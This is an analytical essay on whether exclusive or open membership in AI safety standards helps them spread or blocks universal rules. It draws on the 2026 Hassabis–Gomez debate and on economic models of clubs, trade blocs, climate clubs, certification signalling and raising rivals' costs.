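# Exclusive or Open Membership in AI Safety Standards: Effects on Wider Adoption

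## Who may join an AI safety standard, and why it is disputed

An AI safety standard is a written set of requirements or test methods for AI developers and their models. Some standards, and some schemes for testing models against them, admit only the leading developers or a few governments. People who favour narrow membership expect excluded firms and states to want to join, which would spread the standard. Critics expect outsiders to resist or create an alternative, and they worry that members will lose interest in rules that bind everyone. In 2026 the heads of two AI companies publicly took opposing positions on this question.

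Demis Hassabis, co-founder and then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The body would write test procedures for the most capable AI models, covering areas such as cyber attack, biological threats and signs of deception. A model would count as "frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), which the body would choose and keep updating. Hassabis doesn't specify the benchmarks or the scores.

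Any organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". At first the labs would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved sound, passing them could quickly become a condition for putting a frontier-class model on the US market. Models below the threshold, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. Neither a model's country of origin nor its developer's choice to publish it or keep it private would make a difference. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough.

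Hassabis expects the designation to appeal to developers. He writes that it would carry "significant prestige", and he told Axios in an interview, published as *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that it would be a "prestige kind of asset to have". This is a forecast, and he offers no case in which a similar label had that effect. FINRA provides little evidence for it, because American brokerage firms generally have to belong whether or not membership brings prestige.

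Aidan Gomez, co-founder and chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, replied on 13 September in an essay, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. He argues that a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies are using fear to win control over the rules for everybody, and he calls the result a cartel. He cites two historical cases, American credit rating agencies and European car dealerships, in which he says regulators helped a few incumbents keep others out. Two days later in Toronto, he said that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and that the world should confront the risks in a coordinated way (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

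Both men have something to gain. Hassabis was running one of the labs that his proposed body would certify. He gave up that job in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and he still calls for international standards. Gomez sells "sovereign" AI, models that a customer or a country can run under its own control, and distrust of American gatekeepers helps that business. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) put the value of Cohere's merger with the German firm Aleph Alpha at roughly $20 billion. Gomez also doesn't clearly support rules for all states. Fortune (2026) reported that in June he described broad agreement among G7 leaders and AI executives that democratic countries should coordinate on standards, and a group of democracies would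 also exclude some countries.

"Cartel" ordinarily means competitors who agree to fix prices or hold back output, and the word fits some of the industry's plans better than others. Gomez was responding more directly to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, than to Hassabis. Amodei had just called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and said the US government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Agreeing to slow development comes close to agreeing to hold back output. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement of that kind, though the complaint rests on the companies' public statements.

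Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects remarks by current and former US antitrust officials. Most doubt that the companies need an exemption, and several think existing law leaves room for properly structured cooperation on safety. An official 2014 policy statement already offers some reassurance to firms that exchange technical information about cyber threats, but it does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. On that reading, Hassabis's testing programme is on fairly firm legal ground, but his slowdown clause is not.

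Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has a broader worry that a lawful testing scheme would not remove. Speaking for himself, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". A standard can shut out competitors even if no one fixes prices, and whether it does depends on what exactly is closed.

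### Four questions inside the word "exclusive"

Hassabis's plan includes both a safety standard and a testing regime. The test procedures are a safety standard, as are the good practices he would encourage, such as publishing technical details of a model and vetting key staff. The review before release is a testing regime, meaning an arrangement under which an agreed body examines models against a standard, before or after their release. A standard can exist without a testing regime, in which case developers assess their own compliance.

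Either can be exclusive in several ways, and four questions separate them.

Writing the standard is the most closed part of Hassabis's plan. He told Axios that he imagines a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money. The body would consult the Frontier Labs on the early tests and later build its own. Other countries would get no seat. TechCentral, a South African publication, pointed out that nothing in the framework gives African governments a voice in a body that could decide which models reach their markets.

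On paper, the plan allows any organisation from any country to be certified if it builds a model that meets the benchmarks.

Compliance would be voluntary at first, but later mandatory for every developer that wants to sell a frontier-class model in the United States. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. In remarks that TechCentral quotes, he argues that comparable international bodies in finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

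Frontier labs that comply would get the label and, in time, access to the largest AI market. They would also get some predictability, which they have lacked. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models overnight, with no established procedure for restoring them. The public would benefit if the tests catch dangerous models, including people in countries with no say in the standards body. Exempt firms avoid the cost of testing but don't get the label.

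A club, as used here, is a group that gives its members a benefit it can withhold from others, and an outsider is any firm or state that is not a member. An outsider's loss from exclusion is whatever sales, access or reputation it misses out on because it is not a member. This loss matters for the argument about how a standard spreads. A small company that is exempt from testing may lose nothing until a bank or a ministry starts asking its suppliers whether they hold frontier status. Supporters of exclusivity expect buyers to ask. Critics who say that exclusivity creates barriers to entry assume the same, since membership can't keep anyone out of the market if buyers ignore it.

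### Invitation, threshold and nationality

Outsiders also differ in what they can do about being outside, and this depends on how the club picks its members.

Under exclusion by invitation, the existing members or a government choose who joins. An outsider can lobby, but there is no published condition that it can meet on its own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported in September that the three companies are planning a body based on Hassabis's idea. That body began with a self-selected group of this kind.

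Hassabis proposes limiting certification to models that meet a published capability threshold, which any developer may try to meet. The threshold moves, so a company could lose frontier status without changing anything, because its rivals improved and the body raised the required scores. The threshold also measures only how powerful a model is, and passing the safety tests is a separate step after a model has qualified. If the prestige attaches to the designation, as Hassabis says it will, then an outsider that wants the prestige has to build a stronger model, and a small developer with exemplary safety work cannot earn the label at all. Hassabis might answer that the small developer does not pose the danger the tests are for, which is a good reason to exempt it but does not make the label a reward for safety.

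Outsiders excluded by nationality can do almost nothing to qualify, short of changing their citizenship or home country. The clearest recent example came in June, although it concerned the use of products, not membership of a standard. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Observer, the order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and the company took both models offline for all users. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

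Hassabis rules out nationality as a test for certification, but it may still matter in practice. The body he proposes would answer to the US government and work with the US National Labs on anything that touches national security, and Chinese developers would be giving it their unreleased models. Hassabis does not explain how it would bring in developers such as DeepSeek or Zhipu, which TechCentral calls the plan's clearest gap. Once passing became a condition of sale in the United States, Chinese companies with American customers would have a reason to submit their models, but those without American customers would still have very little reason to do so.

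The plan sets a threshold for certification, but taking part in writing the standard is closer to being by invitation. Gomez's objection applies most strongly to who writes the standard, while Hassabis's defence, that any organisation can qualify, is about certification, so their positions do not contradict each other.

### What "open" means in standards practice

Standards bodies vary considerably in whose input they accept, and neither government-led nor industry-led processes are inherently open. A paper from the law firm WilmerHale notes that government-led processes often let private parties take part, and that industry-led ones may take input from governments and others.

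The nearest thing to an agreed definition comes from trade law. In 2000 the World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, in which member governments discuss product rules that can obstruct trade, adopted six principles for the making of international standards:

- openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part without discrimination, at every stage;
- transparency: interested parties can see what is being drafted and have time to comment;
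- impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour particular suppliers or countries, and it tries to reconcile conflicting views;
- relevance and effectiveness: the standard answers real regulatory or market needs and does not distort competition;
- coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating one another's work;
- the development dimension: poorer countries get practical help to participate.

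Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, concludes that the process used to develop a standard makes it international, regardless of the name of the body that produced it. ASTM has an interest in this interpretation because it is a private body that wants its own standards to count as international. Still, under this interpretation, a body that starts in one country could produce international standards if it lets other countries take part.

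The principles carry some legal weight. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) explains that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to base regulation on international standards, but leaves them some freedom over which standard they choose and how they use it. A standard that qualifies as international therefore has a path into national law that a private club's standard lacks. The agreement covers goods, so it is unclear whether it applies to an AI model that customers use over the internet, and the principles are useful here mainly as a yardstick.

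A national body has no duty to meet these criteria, but Hassabis calls his body a starting point for shared international standards, so they are a fair measure of how far it has to go. It does well on relevance, since he suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter. It falls short on openness and the development dimension because other countries have no part in the drafting. Transparency is harder to judge. Hassabis wants to keep some tests secret from the labs, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to the answers, and few people would want a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons on a public website. These reasons for keeping test content secret would hold even if every government sat on the board, but they don't justify restricting who decides what to test for.

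Here, an open standard is one that any affected party may help write and any party meeting its terms may adopt. An exclusive standard restricts writing, joining or certification to selected parties. Under Hassabis's plan, any party that meets the standard's terms may adopt it, but not every affected party may help write it.

### Two predictions

The supporters' claim and the critics' claim both concern what outsiders and members will do, so evidence can bear on them.

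If exclusion helps a standard spread, outsiders should voluntarily adopt its terms or apply to join, even when this means expense, delay or disclosure. Buyers should also begin to ask suppliers for the certificate. Praise from executives is weak evidence because it commits their firms to nothing. Once the law makes a test compulsory, firms will take it whatever they think of the certificate, so evidence that prestige drives adoption has to come from the voluntary stage or from firms the law does not cover.

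Universal rules are rules that states negotiate in a forum open to all of them and intend to bind them all. If exclusion weakens such rules, we would expect outsiders to set up a rival standard or refuse to recognise the existing one. We would also expect members to make fewer proposals for wider agreements, give them less money and negotiate less substantive texts than they did before the club existed. The comparison with the earlier period is often hard to make, but it is essential because governments and companies that form a small club may have already given up on universal rules. The club would then be a result of their lost interest rather than its cause.

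The inquiries Cohere reported after the June order against Anthropic are weak evidence that outsiders will build a rival safety standard. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, spoke of a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses and of many more from governments, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. This account comes from a competitor of Anthropic, and the customers were looking for another supplier after losing access to a product, not building another standard. Outsiders may also do nothing, since an exempt company whose customers never ask about frontier status has no reason to join or resist. If most outsiders do nothing, both predictions fail.

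They can also both come true. Companies and their governments have different interests, so a Chinese developer might send its models to an American body to satisfy its American customers while the Chinese government funds a rival standard at home. The same club's test methods might also be copied around the world, and its members might take this as proof that a treaty is no longer worth the effort.

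## Models in which excluded firms and states want to join

Hassabis predicts that developers will want his label but does not explain why. Economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations for why outsiders join, mostly by studying trade blocs and climate agreements. They disagree about what leads outsiders to join and whether those who do end up better off.

### How many members a club wants

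James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) extended economic theory to goods that fall between private goods, which one person or family uses, and public goods such as national defence, which everybody shares whether or not they pay. One of his examples was a shared swimming pool. Members can keep non-payers out, and each new member lowers everyone else's dues but also takes up room in the water.

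These two effects together determine the club's best size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool costs 900 a year to run and that each member reduces every other member's enjoyment by 1. With n members, each pays 900/n in dues and loses n − 1 to crowding, and this total is lowest at 30 members. A larger pool would cost more and feel less crowded, so its best number of members would be different. Buchanan solved for the pool size and the number of members together, as Essential Scholars (2023) explains in an introduction to his work.

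The club size that members prefer can exclude people who want to join. If everybody in the example values the pool at 100 a year, the combined benefit to all swimmers peaks at about 50 members, but each of the first 30 would be worse off if they admitted 20 more. Buchanan's theory gives the number of members a club wants, and it assumes that outsiders want to join.

His assumptions only partly fit AI safety. A test method doesn't wear out when more developers use it, and a safety standard does more good the more developers follow it. But crowding does reduce the prestige of a label, because one that five companies hold is more distinguished than one that fifty hold. Members would therefore want a small club if they care about the label and a large one if they care about safety. Hassabis appeals to both motives in his plan but doesn't say which should take priority if they conflict.

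### Why staying out becomes more expensive

In *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (1993), the trade economist Richard Baldwin explained why many governments around 1990 were asking to join trade blocs they had previously been content to stay out of. In Baldwin's model, each government weighs its exporters, who favour membership, against domestic groups that oppose it. Some countries start outside the bloc because opposition is stronger there.

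Then the bloc changes, perhaps by removing more of its internal trade barriers. Firms inside can now sell to each other more cheaply, and exporters outside lose business to them. Those exporters lobby harder for membership, partly because firms fight harder to avoid a loss than to win a gain. The government that was closest to joining now joins. This enlarges the bloc's market, so the exporters still outside lose more business, and the next government joins too. The process stops when, in every country still outside, domestic opposition to joining outweighs the exporters' lobbying.

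In this model, a bloc can attract new members even if nobody likes its rules. Similarly, an AI developer could think a safety test pointless and still apply for the certificate because certified competitors were taking its customers.

Baldwin's mechanism depends on members admitting whoever applies, but he models only the demand for membership, not whether existing members would agree. We have seen that Buchanan's 30 swimmers would not. If members refuse, pressure from excluded exporters still builds, but it may lead to another bloc instead. A trade bloc's tariffs also discriminate against outsiders from the first day, whereas a voluntary safety certificate doesn't disadvantage outsiders until buyers start to care about it. Economists have since tested the domino theory on trade agreements, where an initial penalty is safest to assume.

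### Voluntary coalitions stay small

Members can withhold market access from outsiders, but they often can't withhold safety. If a test keeps a dangerous model off the market, people everywhere are safer, including the customers of developers that never paid for a test. An outsider can therefore free-ride, enjoying the benefit while others bear the cost. Economists have studied this problem most closely for climate change.

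*Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) sets out a standard model in which cooperation quickly becomes difficult. Each country decides how much pollution to cut. In the simplest version, each unit that any country cuts gives every country a benefit of 1, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because further cuts would cost it more than 1 per unit. Members of a coalition also count each other's benefits, so in a coalition of four each member cuts 4 units.

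Suppose one of the four countries leaves. Its own costs fall from 8 to 0.5, saving it 7.5. It cuts 3 units less than before, and the three remaining members each cut 1 unit less because they have one fewer partner's benefits to consider. Total cuts therefore fall by 6. The country loses 6 from this but saves 7.5, so it is better off leaving. In a coalition of three, the saving and the loss are both 4, so no member gains by leaving. Three is therefore the largest stable coalition, however many countries there are in the world.

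*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) models a world of ten identical countries, which settle into five pairs. The average carbon price (the charge on each ton of carbon dioxide) is then only a fifth of the level that would be best for all ten together. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, uses the term "small coalition paradox" to describe how a coalition can have many members or require a lot of them, but not both.

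The free-rider problem is probably milder for AI developers than for polluters. A company whose model causes a disaster loses customers and faces lawsuits, so it has its own reasons to test. But it doesn't bear all of the harm, and waiting 30 days before a release hurts its business.

### How a tariff changes the choice

Nordhaus's remedy is to penalize countries that stay out. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

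He considered a more targeted version, a duty on the carbon emitted in producing each import, and concluded that it would do little to increase participation because most of a country's emissions don't come from making exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would hardly affect its power sector. The European Union's carbon border charge is closer to this targeted duty than to the uniform tariff.

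A rule against selling uncertified models in a club's market works like the targeted duty, since it affects only firms that sell AI there. To reproduce Nordhaus's result, a club would have to penalise unrelated trade from an outside developer's whole country, which Hassabis has not proposed.

Nordhaus uses the United States to illustrate the tariff's effect, assuming the other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25 a ton. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining.

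Most of that change comes from a $36.7 billion trade gain that the United States makes as a member by taxing imports from countries outside the club. This gain shrinks as the club grows and fewer outsiders remain, so the last countries to join do so mainly to avoid the penalty for staying out. That penalty can still be substantial for a large economy. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it were the only region outside a club with a 2% tariff.

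He then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. A club counted as stable if no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving. Some of the results show how participation depends on both settings:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 to $100 | 0% | No region joins |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 regions |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | All 15 regions |
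| $50 | 2% | No stable club; about 3 regions on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 regions |
| $100 | 9% | No stable club; about 4 regions on average |
| $100 | 10% | Still fewer than 15 regions |

The first row supports Tom Wheeler's doubt about a voluntary stage, but only partly, because Nordhaus's members get no label that might win them customers. The lower rows show that stricter terms can reduce membership. A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive without increasing the damage that a given tariff does to an outsider. At $100 a ton and moderate tariffs, so many countries stay out and accept the tariff that the world's average carbon price is lower than with a $50 target. Using a similar model, Bourany (2024) also finds that the club can bring in more countries only by lowering its carbon tax. An AI standard that required long delays or costly redesign would need a larger penalty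 for staying out than one that required a published test report.

Participation also varies by region. Canada joins in 88% of the cases with a tariff, China in 63% and South Africa in 45%. Regions are most likely to join if they trade a lot, can cut emissions cheaply and would suffer badly from climate change. The closest equivalent among AI companies would be a developer that sells heavily into the club's market and already does most of the testing.

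These results depend on the assumptions that no rival club can form and that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus lets countries choose only between one global club and no club, partly because there would otherwise be too many possible groupings to compute. He proposes changing trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, and he warns that tying climate policy to trade carries serious dangers for the trading system.

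His tariff works partly because it benefits the countries that impose it, so they have no reason to stop. The same feature should worry anyone who shares Andrew Ferguson's concern about barriers to entry. If an AI club's members earn more when outsiders are excluded, their threat to exclude them is credible, but they also have a motive to refuse new members.

### What happens when outsiders retaliate

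Hagen and Schneider (2021) let outsiders respond with tariffs of their own and found that tariffs make membership more attractive when the club is large but less attractive when it is small.

Their 2017 draft shows why, using countries of equal size. Every club member is in a tariff fight with every outsider. A country loses more than it gains from each fight, so it prefers the side that leaves it with fewer opponents. If five of 15 countries are in the club, a member faces ten opponents but would face only four if it left, so the tariffs give it a reason to leave. If 12 are in the club, a member faces three opponents but would face 11 if it left, which is a reason to stay. With N countries, a member faces the same number of opponents either way when the club has (N + 1)/2 members, which is eight here.

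Hagen and Schneider then replaced the equal countries with a detailed model of world trade and energy use, with the same 15 regions as Nordhaus's model, and checked all 32,767 possible coalitions. When outsiders could retaliate, a world with no club was always stable, and a club had to cover well over half of world GDP before sanctions helped hold it together. At a 2% tariff and a carbon price of $25, a region that founded a club on its own would lose between roughly $10 billion (the United States) and $30 billion (China) a year. Nordhaus had estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion by doing the same if no one retaliated.

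The trade model produced one result more favourable to voluntary cooperation than Nordhaus's model did. Even without tariffs, a coalition covering 58% of world GDP was stable at the lowest carbon price, partly because members could pass some of their costs on to trading partners. But this coalition, though wide, required little of its members and reduced world emissions by only about 1%.

In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of their published article, Hagen and Schneider add that a club that uses sanctions needs both Europe and the United States. They also warn that a club can grow and still leave the world worse off, because the tariffs disrupt trade. In their 2022 follow-up, announced in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, they recommend sanctions for keeping members in a global club but advise small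 clubs against them.

The outsider's size also matters. The 2017 draft describes work by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford, who found that even a trade war would not be a credible way to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, because it has too much power in world markets.

These percentages are for carbon and general trade and should not be applied to AI, but the reasoning about opponents does apply. An outside government could respond to an AI club by barring the members' models from its own market. Hassabis's body would begin as a club with one member, and that member would be in the weaker position unless its market for AI were larger than all the markets that might close in return. American companies might have that advantage today, depending on how many governments acted together.

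### Joining without approving

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber examines the same pressure from the side of states that give in to it, joining international institutions even though they preferred the time before those institutions existed. A group of states that can benefit by going ahead alone doesn't need to threaten anybody, because going ahead takes away the others' option of keeping things as they were. The others must then either join or be shut out, and they may well join.

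One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. On his account, Mexico's government sought a deal after the one the United States and Canada signed in 1988 put Mexican exporters at a disadvantage in their largest market. Mexico's choice showed that it preferred membership to being left out, but not that it preferred the new arrangement to the years when neither neighbour had such a deal.

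Buchanan built his theory on consent. *Retrospectives*, a 2021 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes his clubs as a way for each person to pay exactly what he wants for a shared good. Someone who dislikes the pool can stay at home and be no worse off than before it opened. In Gruber's cases, those who stay out are worse off than before, so we can no longer infer from their joining that they approve.

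Most countries come out ahead in Nordhaus's simulations. With a tariff, regions ended up worse off than they would be without cooperation in only about 12% of cases. The club gives them something they value, a more stable climate, and this usually outweighs what they pay. An AI club could have the same effect on outsiders who believe that its tests prevent serious harm. Outsiders who think the tests protect large American companies would be in the position Gruber describes. If Cohere applied for frontier certification next year, that would not show that Gomez had changed his mind about who should write the rules.

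Gruber's argument is hard to test because it depends on what a government would have preferred in a situation that no longer exists, and governments have reasons to misreport that preference. There is still some indirect evidence, since a reluctant member is likely to have opposed the club before it formed, to try to change the rules once inside, and to leave if the penalty for leaving disappears. The argument also requires a founding group that can manage without the others, which a safety club could not do if its members lost business to less careful outsiders.

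### Certificates when buyers can't see safety

Buyers can penalise outsiders without government help if they use a certificate to judge what they can't inspect. A bank that licenses an AI model, for example, has little way to tell how carefully the developer tested it. George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to show in 1970 that buyers in this position pay only for average quality, which drives the better sellers away. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a seller can escape the problem by doing something that a worse seller would not find worth copying.

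A certificate does this only if it costs careful developers less than careless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that buyers will pay 10 more for a certified model. A careful developer spends 6 to pass, since it has already done most of the work, and a careless one would have to spend 14. Only the careful developer applies, so buyers can infer that a certified model comes from a careful developer. If the careless developer finds a way to pass for 8, for example by training its model on leaked test questions, both apply and buyers can no longer make that inference. This reasoning supports Hassabis's wish to keep some tests secret.

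As careful developers get certified, buyers grow more suspicious of those that haven't been. The most careful of the remaining developers then has the most to gain by applying, and once it is certified, the same is true of the next most careful. But buyers have reason to be suspicious of an uncertified developer only if any developer is free to apply. When members choose who may be certified, an uncertified company may be unsafe or may never have been invited, and buyers can't tell which. Closing certification therefore weakens the signal that was supposed to make outsiders want it. Hassabis's "Frontier Lab" label would be a poor signal of safety even if certification were open to all, because developers earn it by building a powerful model.

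### An invented example with ten firms

An example with made-up numbers combines these mechanisms. Ten firms outside a safety standard each earn 100 a year. Compliance would cost the first firm 2 a year, the second 4, and so on up to 20 for the tenth. At the start, 5% of sales go to buyers who insist on the certificate, and this share rises by 2 percentage points for each firm that joins. A firm joins if it would otherwise lose more in sales than compliance would cost.

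In the first round each firm stands to lose 5, so the firms with costs of 2 and 4 join. The share rises to 9%, which brings in the firms with costs of 6 and 8. Two more join in each round after that. By the fifth round 21% of sales are at risk, and the last two firms, with costs of 18 and 20, join.

Small changes to the set-up lead to very different outcomes. The last column of the table below compares the ten firms' combined earnings with what they earned before the certificate existed.

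| Version | Firms that join | Final share of buyers who insist | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may join, share starts at 5% | 10 | 25% | 110 |
| Anyone may join, share starts at 1% | 0 | 1% | 10 |
| Only the four cheapest may join | 4 | 13% | 98 |
| A rival certificate is available | 2 | 9% | 50 |

When the share starts at 1%, even the firm with a cost of 2 has no reason to join, so none do. Any starting share above 2% eventually brings in all ten firms, while any share below it brings in none. This threshold is so sharp because the costs are evenly spaced. If the six firms with the highest costs each faced an extra cost of 4, the standard would stop spreading at four members even though nobody had barred the rest.

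The firms lose most in the version where everybody joins, because each pays for compliance and ends up with the same customers as before. The table illustrates Gruber's point with numbers, but it leaves out any gains to buyers and the public from safer products.

If only the four firms with the lowest compliance costs may join, the other six lose 13 each, or 78 in total. Of those six, only the two with costs of 10 and 12 would apply at that stage if they could. The remaining four would have to spend between 14 and 20 to comply, so they have good reason to want membership to stay closed. They are better off excluded with a loss of 13 than they would be if the standard had kept spreading.

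The rival certificate costs 1 a year and satisfies half of the buyers who insist on a certificate. Firms can switch each year, and only those that join the original raise the share of buyers who insist. The firm with a cost of 2 joins the original at once, which raises the share to 7%. The rival would then cost the next firm 4.5, counting the fee and the buyers it doesn't satisfy, so that firm pays 4 to join the original. This raises the share to 9% and the total cost of the rival to 5.5, which is less than the 6 that the third firm would pay to comply with the original. The third firm and the seven with higher costs therefore choose the rival. Together those eight lose 60 less than they would if every firm joined the original, so they could afford to spend a good deal on setting up the rival.

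## Models in which a small group blocks wider rules

The discussion so far has mostly concerned whether outsiders join, stay out or set up a rival. Members can also block a universal agreement, because it needs their consent and they may see no reason to extend a small agreement that already gives them what they want. Trade economists took up this problem in the early 1990s.

Talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, broke down in December 1990, while countries in North America and Europe were pressing ahead with trade deals among themselves. In 1991, the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether such blocs were "building blocks of, rather than stumbling blocks to, GATT-wide free trade". Economists disagreed, as Baldwin recounts in *Big-Think Regionalism* (2008), his survey of the theory. Larry Summers thought blocs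 were as likely to speed up general liberalisation as to slow it down. Paul Krugman considered them "more a symptom than a cause" of the GATT's decline.

Under Baldwin's strict definition, trade blocs are a stumbling block if countries would reach universal free trade with the blocs banned but cannot reach it without the ban. If Krugman was right, the blocs of 1990 did not meet this definition, because the wider talks would have failed anyway. An AI club whose members had already given up on universal rules would not meet it either.

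### When members are already satisfied

Levy (1997), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, showed how a trade bloc could obstruct wider free trade even if none of its members wished outsiders harm. In his model each country decides by majority vote, so the median voter determines the outcome. Freer trade always gives this voter the benefit of a wider variety of goods, but it may also reduce what she earns from her labour and savings, for instance if she lives on wages and the new partner has much cheaper labour.

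Suppose, with invented numbers, that universal free trade would give a voter 8 in variety and cost her 5 in wages, a net gain of 3. A pact with one similar country would give her 5 in variety and cost her 1 in wages, a net gain of 4. If the universal agreement comes to a vote first, she supports it, because 3 is better than nothing. If the pact comes first, she supports it, then votes against the universal agreement because it would reduce her gain from 4 to 3.

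Levy found that trade pacts between countries with similar supplies of labour and capital are the most likely to block wider agreements, because they provide much of the variety of goods that wider trade would offer, with little disruption to incomes. A handful of frontier developers, or a few rich democracies, might resemble these countries. If they already test models in much the same way, they can easily recognise each other's results, while a universal agreement could require concessions to governments that want technology or money in return.

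Levy also drew the stronger conclusion that a partial agreement can never add support for the universal one. If the universal agreement would leave the voter worse off than at the start, she already rejects it. She accepts a partial agreement only if it leaves her better off, and the universal one then looks even worse by comparison. If the universal agreement would leave her better off, she would have accepted it anyway, so a partial agreement either makes no difference to her vote or turns it into a no.

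For this to hold, the voter has to know all the payoffs in advance, the same voter has to stay decisive, and the pact must not change what the universal agreement would be worth. Baldwin's survey covers several models that relax these assumptions or give outsiders a way round the veto:

- In a model by Shang-Jin Wei and Jeffrey Frankel, workers don't know whether free trade would help or hurt them. A limited pact shows them, and enough of them may turn out to be winners for the universal agreement to pass. A pilot testing scheme could do the same for developers who fear that a 30-day review would leak their secrets.
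- Baldwin's own "juggernaut" argument is that a pact shrinks the industries that compete with imports. Their lobby is then weaker when the next negotiation comes round.
- Members can veto a universal agreement but usually can't stop other countries from signing deals with each other. If one country has pacts with two others, and those two then sign their own, all three trade duty-free without a universal negotiation. AI testing bodies could recognise each other's results in pairs in the same way, although a web of such deals would not be universal rules in the sense used here.

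Levy's result also requires that outsiders be no worse off after the pact than before it. In the domino theory and Gruber's account of Mexico, exclusion hurts outsiders. If a pact lowers an outsider's payoff from 0 to −4, the outsider will accept a universal agreement worth −2 that it would have refused before. Although members' support can only fall, as Levy says, the outsider's can rise. Whether a small club helps or hinders universal rules therefore depends partly on who was blocking them before the club formed.

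### When members profit from others' exclusion

Levy's voters are content with what they have. In Krishna's *Regionalism and Multilateralism* (1998), firms have a more direct motive because the pact brings them business that outsiders used to have. Economists call this trade diversion. Buyers switch from an outside supplier to a member because the member no longer pays a tariff.

Baldwin gives a simplified version with three countries. Each has one firm, which sells in all three. Suppose production costs nothing, the price in each country starts at 12 and falls by 1 for every unit sold there, and each country charges a tariff of 2 on every imported unit. Each firm chooses how much to sell in each country to maximize its profit, given what the other two sell. Two of the countries then drop their tariffs on each other's goods.

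| Arrangement | Profit of a member's firm | Profit of the outsider's firm | Price in a member country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs everywhere | 24 | 24 | 4 |
| Pact between two countries | 28.5 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| Free trade among all three | 27 | 27 | 3 |

Before the pact, all three firms would earn more under free trade, so they would support it. Once the pact exists, a member's firm would lose 1.5 by moving to free trade. It would earn 5 more in the outsider's market, where it would no longer pay the tariff, but it would lose 3.25 in each of the pact's two markets, where the outsider would now compete on equal terms. Buyers in the pact would gain from the lower price, but Krishna's governments care about their firms' profits, so the members would still reject free trade.

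Krishna concluded that the more trade a pact diverts, the more likely it is to make wider liberalisation politically impossible. Even very poor countries can have a motive to block liberalisation. Baldwin cites small developing countries that opposed a general opening of agricultural trade because it would have made their privileged access to European markets worthless. He also describes pacts in which a large country grants access in return for help with something else, such as drug enforcement. A government that could exchange admission to an AI club for diplomatic favours would likewise have a reason to restrict admission.

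For AI companies, the size of the effect depends on how much business outsiders had before the club formed. If outsiders had few customers in the club's market, the club diverts little business from them, and members lose little by admitting them. Members have more to protect if outsiders were winning customers from them. The AI case could be worse than the trade case for a developer that already sells freely abroad, because wider membership would only bring it more competition, whereas a member's firm in the trade example gets 5 back from the outsider's market when it opens.

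### When the requirement itself shuts rivals out

A standard can handicap competitors without any tariff or membership rule. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm can drive competitors out by raising their costs as well as by cutting its own prices. It may even accept higher costs itself if its rivals' higher costs let it raise its price by more than its own costs rise.

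According to Hviid and Olczak in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, the two economists considered raising rivals' costs more credible than predatory pricing. A predator loses money first and recovers it only if the rival leaves the market, whereas a firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they stay.

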